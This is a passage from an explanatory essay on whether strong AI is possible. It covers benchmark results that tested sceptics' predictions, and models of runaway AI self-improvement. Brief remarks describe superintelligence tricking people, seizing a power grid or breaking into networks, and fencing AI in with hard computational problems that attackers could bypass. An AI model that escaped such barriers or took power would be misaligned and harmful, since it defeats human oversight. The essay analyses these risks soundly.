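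Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would rule out things that machines already do. It uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, yet neural networks have been doing so since 2012. It would even show that a machine cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which only requires averaging the pixels. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on human intelligence being general, so the fact that labelling photographs is a narrower task can't explain why the proof should hold for human behaviour and fail for photographs.

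Their description of today's systems creates a similar difficulty. They say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance. But a chatbot's replies to a question are usually sensible, while a random string of words almost never is, because there are vastly more strings than sensible replies. A defender could say that the theorem concerns growth, and that chatbots will fail as situations get more complex. That may be true, but a theorem about growth doesn't establish how complex a situation has to be before they fail, and people never face situations of unlimited complexity.

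Van Rooij and colleagues could best reply by pointing to their remark that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes the hard patterns, since somebody could work out a hash function by hand. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the person's written working, they may be much easier to learn from. If they leave it out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting coded messages without seeing the secret key. Other people couldn't do that either, so a machine that failed at it could still be at human level.

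Guerzhoy also reports that van Rooij stresses that a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently, so they are not wholly arbitrary. But this condition still allows hash functions and strings that no person would ever write. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, suit images particularly well. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution has given them a brain that suits the task. If a suitable starting point makes the problem manageable for children, anyone repairing the proof would have to explain why no engineer could find one for a machine.

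Guerzhoy does not claim that machine learning will lead to AGI. Even if his argument is correct, human behaviour might still be intractable to learn. Van Rooij and Guest have not softened their view. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of a later paper of theirs, they warn that research based on AI models will never adequately replace understanding and replicating human thought.

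Even a sound proof would apply only to machines that behave like people. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as more or less the same, but strong AI only has to match people's results. The chess program in Häggström's example improves by playing against itself and does not need to make the moves a person would. A system could write software or design chemicals in a way no human would and still be strong AI.

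### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith do not use complexity theory at all. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which in outline runs:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough.
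4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

In what Landgrebe and Smith call a complex system, what happens next depends on much more than the last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information. They say that an approximate model of such a system will deviate exponentially from reality. They count turbulence in a fluid among the simplest cases and the brain as a far harder one. They also consider conversation too complex to model. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to reply appropriately throughout any given conversation. In 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did reply appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

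His main objection to step 3 is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what is provably impossible with what nobody yet knows how to do. They compare their conclusion to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Turing supposed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive none. They offer a long survey of existing methods and projects, which at most shows that nobody knows how to model the brain with present mathematics. They admit that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that modelling the brain would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled that out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

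Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it conflicts with well-established laws, but Landgrebe and Smith don't name any law that AGI would break.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs a perfect model, since people get by in a complex world with very incomplete ones. Drivers cannot predict traffic exactly, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. A balloonist needs to know how hot air behaves but can ignore the individual atoms. Engineers built steam engines without being able to analyse everything that happens inside them. Rapaport therefore distinguishes emulation, which copies the way a brain produces its results, from simulation, which produces the same results in any way that works. Most AI researchers want only simulation. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone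 who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

This second objection is more damaging because it would stand even if somebody proved that an exact model of the brain is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that every approximate model falls short of what people do with their own approximate models. Their examples don't show this. They say that a machine with an inadequate model of language might miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do both, and Rapaport remarks that a machine with these failings might still rule the world.

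### Hard problems for any machine

A strong AI would not have to solve NP-hard problems efficiently, because people are intelligent and can't do so either. Such problems could still limit what it can do once built. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, makes this argument in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He complains that people who fear superintelligence usually assume it has godlike powers of computation and discuss only whether it could trick people or seize a power grid. Nobody can prove a theorem about the powers of intelligence, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness is a technically defined property of problems, so it limits every computer that tries to solve them, however clever its program is. If P does not equal NP, as experts believe, a superintelligence has no efficient method that always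 finds the shortest round trip through a list of cities, or the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

Adams suggests that people could build barriers around AI out of such problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages, and he expects AI systems to run into plenty of natural ones anyway. He does not claim to have worked this out in detail, but he thinks anyone who demands extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research, should justify them with a theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

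He is right that a superintelligence could not do everything, and right to be suspicious of stories that depend on unlimited computation. But hardness may not make it much less dangerous, because many hard problems have solutions that are easy to find and nearly as good as the best. If the factory manager always gives the longest remaining job to the machine with the least work so far, the schedule will never take more than about 22 per cent longer than the best possible one. A machine that planned shipping routes or a military campaign slightly better than people could gain an advantage without finding the perfect plan. Like the limits of prediction, hardness alone does not show how large that advantage could be, because people face the same hard problems.

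The warning also does not depend on a technical definition of intelligence. One can ask whether a machine does specific tasks, such as writing software or breaking into a computer network, better than people. Complexity theory does not rule that out for either task.

A barrier made of hard problems would work only if the problems were hard in practice, not just in the worst case. Roney-Dougal notes that most modern encryption relies on the apparent difficulty of breaking large numbers into their prime factors. Nobody has proved that this problem is NP-hard, and a large enough quantum computer could solve it efficiently. Even encryption that is unbreakable in practice doesn't protect a system against attackers who bypass it. Guessing a good password may take longer than the age of the universe, but an attacker can instead find a bug in the login software or persuade an employee to give the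 password away.

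## How have predictions about the limits of AI fared?

Most predictions that current methods could not do a particular intellectual task have failed, often within a few years. Predictions that AI would stay unreliable over long tasks, or clumsy in the physical world, have held up better. Four researchers made the best-known predictions, each for a different reason. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to found the company AMI, says language models have no model of the world. Marcus says they generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data, and Mitchell says they lack common sense. François Chollet, a software engineer, says they need far too much experience to acquire a new skill. These reasons imply that larger language models will not be enough to produce strong AI, but not that strong AI is impossible.

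### Common sense

Mitchell's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* retells Searle's story of the burned hamburger to show what the language programs of the time could not understand. She also discusses Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. The best program she reports got about 61 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Marcus, 2022) acknowledges that several programs had passed 90 per cent by the end of 2019. Mitchell answered that programs could exploit statistical shortcuts without understanding the sentences. She may be right, but the schemas are no longer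 an example of something programs can't do.

LeCun made a more specific prediction in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Before the end of the year, GPT-3.5, which was trained on text, could answer questions about such situations.

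LeCun still holds the general view. In November 2026, IT之家 reported his comparison between a language model's training text and what a child sees. The training text is twenty to thirty trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) at three bytes each, which comes to a little under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at about two megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through the eyes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees each second is the same as the second before. People who are blind from birth get almost none of this visual data and still grow up with human intelligence.

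Newer models do make some of the mistakes he would expect. In 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, he gives the example of someone asking whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too. The test set *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint like this one. Models averaged 40 per cent on them. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73 per cent, and the older GPT-4o Mini got none right.

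### Learning unfamiliar tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data. He designed a test called ARC to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

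Language models used to do badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024, and Chollet doubted that larger models of the same kind would do much better. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, but Chollet accepted the result as a breakthrough. He added that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to that level, so he may have been right to doubt that size alone would be enough.

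The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Reasoning models got single-digit scores at first. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A month later the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent.

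Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features designed by OpenAI. Only the lower score can be compared directly with other models' scores.

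Chollet was right that a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the next, since the best models scored close to zero on each new version of ARC when it came out. But models have overcome the weaknesses he found faster each time. The original ARC took them five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced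 Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections may explain some of the rise, but a model that could solve nearly all the error-free problems would have scored far more than 5 per cent on the old version too.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of a more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

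The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for a solution. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

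Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, though Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mathematicians are still working out whether the November proof contains new concepts. If it doesn't, a machine has used existing concepts to settle a question that people had failed to settle for 167 years. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that this earlier proof used many things that "people had toyed with" but never put together.

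These results also bear on a list that Marcus published in May 2022, in an open letter to Elon Musk. He named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

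The last prediction seems unlikely to hold until 2029, since Claude's proof was already in that form. The prediction about the kitchen is much safer, and the one about code may be too, because Marcus required reliability.

Many specialists underestimated this progress as well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't prove that these experts are too cautious about strong AI. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050, but the institute asked them about a machine that outdoes most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which requires much more than passing tests.

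### Apple's puzzles

Marcus's view seemed to gain strong support in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
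- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs (31 moves), but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help.

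In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus noted that language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but thought the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI seemed "truly remote". Seventeen months later a newer Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so failure at the puzzle was a poor guide to what this line of models could do in mathematics. Marcus could reply that Claude had Lean to check its work, and that Lean is the kind of exact, rule-based program he has long argued neural networks need to be combined with.

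*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, criticised the design of the Apple team's tests. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the team had counted models as failing it. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because the lists of moves were so long. When he asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

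The criticism of River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases. But they pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The argument about length is weaker. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before they ran out of space. Standard programs for solving the puzzle are probably in the training data, so writing one out shows little about whether a model can follow the steps.

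Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not explain a failure, but the model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs. It easily solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with far fewer workable sequences of moves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy. The collapse is therefore real, but researchers disagree about its cause.

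### Small errors and sudden collapse

Utsho and colleagues assume that a model which really reasons would get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, so that a sudden drop indicates pattern-matching. By their own arithmetic, however, accuracy could also collapse without any change in the model's method. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of getting L moves right is about p^L, and every extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles L. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, it would solve seven discs 88 per cent of the time, ten discs 36 per cent and twelve discs 2 per cent.

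Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real models badly and proposed a better one. They suppose that small errors in how a model directs its attention add up until they cross a threshold and a wrong token comes out. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and two other numbers: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. With two such directions, the formula reduces to

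accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula usually fitted well but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, but the data are public.

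LeCun had argued in 2023 that accumulating errors doom language models, because the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. This would be a serious limit if nothing could correct the errors along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that sometimes something can. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system asks a model for one move at a time, discards badly formatted answers, and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the vote picks the right move with probability

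1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99 per cent, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of finishing all million moves without error. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99 per cent.

The method needs a task that somebody has already divided into small steps, and a model that at each step is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The Tower of Hanoi is ideal, but a year-long research project is unsuitable because part of the work is deciding what the steps should be.

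### Reliability on long tasks

METR, a non-profit, tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. It later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

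An employer would not keep someone who failed half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that models may have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 14 minutes.

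In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a single success rate hides much of what users need to know. Besides success rate, they measure whether an AI agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in the instructions, can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious damage when it fails. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They later corrected a mistake in one of their consistency measures, and they present the scheme as a working measure of reliability rather than a new definition.

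This is the best evidence on the sceptics' side, because it explains how a model can do very well on tests and still be unfit to run a department. It is less reassuring about danger, because a system that breaks into a computer network on half its attempts is dangerous even though it is unreliable.

### The physical world

LeCun now bases much of his argument on robots. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which he described as predictable sequences. But according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within approved areas. 鉅亨網 cites a 2025 study of seven models that control robots, which succeeded far less often when the lighting or camera angle changed.

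LeCun wants to build "world models" instead, which would predict the consequences of actions before choosing one. Early results are modest. One small model succeeded in 96 per cent of trials on a simple control task. He also predicts that by early 2027 it will be obvious to everyone that AI needs a new approach. That is only a few weeks away, and the autumn's results in mathematics do not support his prediction.

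His claim about the physical world has fared much better than his prediction about the table. But a machine could count as strong AI without being able to drive or cook.

### Uneven ability

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence is not a single quantity. If they are right, AI's mistakes about car washes don't conflict with its proofs of famous theorems. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and say that no scale can rank all these abilities without arbitrary choices about how much each one counts. AI is likely to be "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others, even within one field. For instance, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode scored 47 per cent on *BrainBench* questions about negation and exceptions, while the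 older and much weaker GPT-4o Mini scored 73 per cent.

If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant proof shows whether a machine has general intelligence. Sceptics can no longer safely predict that present methods will never manage a given self-contained intellectual task with a checkable answer. Mitchell's schemas, LeCun's table and most of Chollet's puzzles were tasks of this kind. Doubts about long, open-ended work and about the physical world remain reasonable, because errors there are harder to detect and undo. Developers are also changing the methods by adding long reasoning, outside tools and automatic checks to language models. LeCun and Marcus may be right that language models alone will never be enough, but the first premise of the risk argument is only that people will build strong AI, by whatever method works.

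## Would AI improve itself in a runaway process?

AI already helps people improve AI, but in late 2026 this feedback does not seem strong enough to run away by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion from a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, though they think the feedback is getting stronger. They separate three ideas that people often confuse. AI research is automatable if AI can make technical improvements at least as well as human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI would keep improving faster and faster even without more researchers or chips. In an intelligence explosion, AI's abilities would, in theory, go to infinity in a finite time. AI could take over all the research without progress accelerating, because each new discovery might be harder to make than the last.

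### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

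The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more precise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
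3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that intelligent systems will not be prevented from using their abilities by, for example, a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if nothing dramatic happened in any one year.

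Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks an opponent's most promising reply is to deny this. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in one generation of machines leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers doubts that returns will shrink like this. He points out that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, who would have designed nothing important, was enough for Alan Turing to design a computer.

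Thorstad (2024) answers in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this second objection because his argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, as programming plausibly does. But Chalmers then has to show that a machine that became vastly better at programming would also become better at things people care about, such as science or war, and he calls this an open question.

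### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks machines doing research would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

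This is a good objection to the simplest version of the runaway, which Yudkowsky described in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once AI systems do the designing, their speed doubles after two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

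Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found falling research productivity in every industry they looked at.

But their figures for chips barely change Yudkowsky's result. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more work than the one before. Designers who also became twice as fast with each doubling would still finish each one in about 57 per cent of the time the previous one took. All the doublings would fit into less than five years instead of four, so ideas can get harder to find without preventing a runaway. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes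 the related objection that it is hardly surprising if researchers have to work harder to double a density that is already 32 million times what it was.

The weak point in Yudkowsky's version is the assumption that faster computers speed up the whole process of designing and making chips. Intel has long used its own chips to design the next ones. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who describes this as a direct feedback loop that has changed our lives but has not run away. Faster chips did not speed up factory construction or replace the hundreds of people who worked on each design.

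### What counts as twice as intelligent?

In Bostrom's version of the argument, in *Superintelligence*, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. If a machine then supplied the effort itself, its intelligence would double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18 months.

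Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, as Bloom and colleagues show, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. He is right about the effort, but his conclusion holds only if every doubling of chip density counts as an equal step in intelligence. If intelligence is proportional to chip density, each unit of intelligence has become far easier to add, because density has grown millions of times while the effort has grown only 18 times.

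He does not treat intelligence as proportional to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

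Some of these scales have the same problem. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. It is safer to ask how much each improvement in software speeds up the search for further improvements, without measuring intelligence at all.

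### A model of the feedback

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs for a given result. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on it so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

The number r is the return to research. Doubling the total amount of research multiplies A by about 2.8 if r is 1.5, and by about 1.6 if r is 0.7. If AI does all the research at a rate proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r).

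If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises and every doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is less than 1, AI still improves, but more and more slowly. When the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| Return to research, r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 53 years |
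| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 4.4 years |

With r at 1.5, the model fits infinitely many doublings into about 4.85 years. That can't happen, since chips and energy are finite and no program can do useful work in zero steps. The model would stop being accurate at some point, and the important question is how far AI would improve before then. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population, that predicted an infinite population by 2026.

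*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a "reproduction number", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of ability, so a runaway process could begin before AI reaches human level, or could still not have begun long after.

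### Estimates of the return to research

Several economists have tried to use the history of software to estimate the returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), and report that on those studies' estimates AI algorithms would not keep improving faster and faster without an extra source of feedback. This does not show that r is below 1, because in the model above progress slows whatever r is if the amount of research done each year stays the same. The dispute is over what happens when better AI also does more research.

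Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect widely varying estimates of both. By one estimate, AI algorithms improve threefold a year for the first stage of training, and by another, they improve tenfold a year for the whole process. The number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold. If research effort grew as fast as the number of chips, r would be about 0.9 with the threefold estimate and 1.9 with the tenfold one. If effort only doubled each year, r would be about 1.6 even with the threefold estimate.

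The available figures are consistent with both a runaway process and a gradual slowdown. Companies could narrow this range of outcomes by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model and how they divide their research spending between people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this information, and say that no data are available on how much computing power is used to run AI systems as researchers.

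### When computing power is fixed

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. The simple model leaves this out when it assumes that an AI twice as good does research twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and that experiments used the rest.

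Suppose that with a fixed number of chips, research speeds up only with the square root of A, so that AI four times as good does research twice as fast. A runaway then requires r to be greater than 2 instead of 1. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take about 12 per cent longer than the last, whereas in the simple model it would take 21 per cent less time. If research could not go faster without more chips, no value of r would produce a runaway.

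How far good ideas can replace experiments therefore matters as much as r, and nobody knows the answer. One attempt to estimate it was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more small experiments, but some improvements only show up in large models, and experiments on those would still take a lot of computing power. Companies can also strengthen the feedback by buying more chips with the money their AI earns, but chip factories and power stations take years to build.

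More generally, Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the process and the rest takes as long as before, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. For example, if a chip's software already gets half the performance the chip is capable of, AI can at most double that performance by improving the software. But even a spurt could matter a great deal, because if AI research went ten times faster, a decade's work would take a year.

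### Chollet's environment

Chollet objected to the idea of a brain that improves by itself. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. He thought that civilisation as a whole designs AI and has long been improving itself at a roughly linear pace.

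MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts that any mind needs some experience, but denies that the amount needed must make learning slow. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, with books, teachers and recorded games. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself. This is strong evidence that a machine can outdo a civilisation at some tasks, but weaker evidence about AI research, because a program can play millions of games of Go at almost no cost and gets each result immediately. Training a large AI model for an experiment costs far more and can take weeks.

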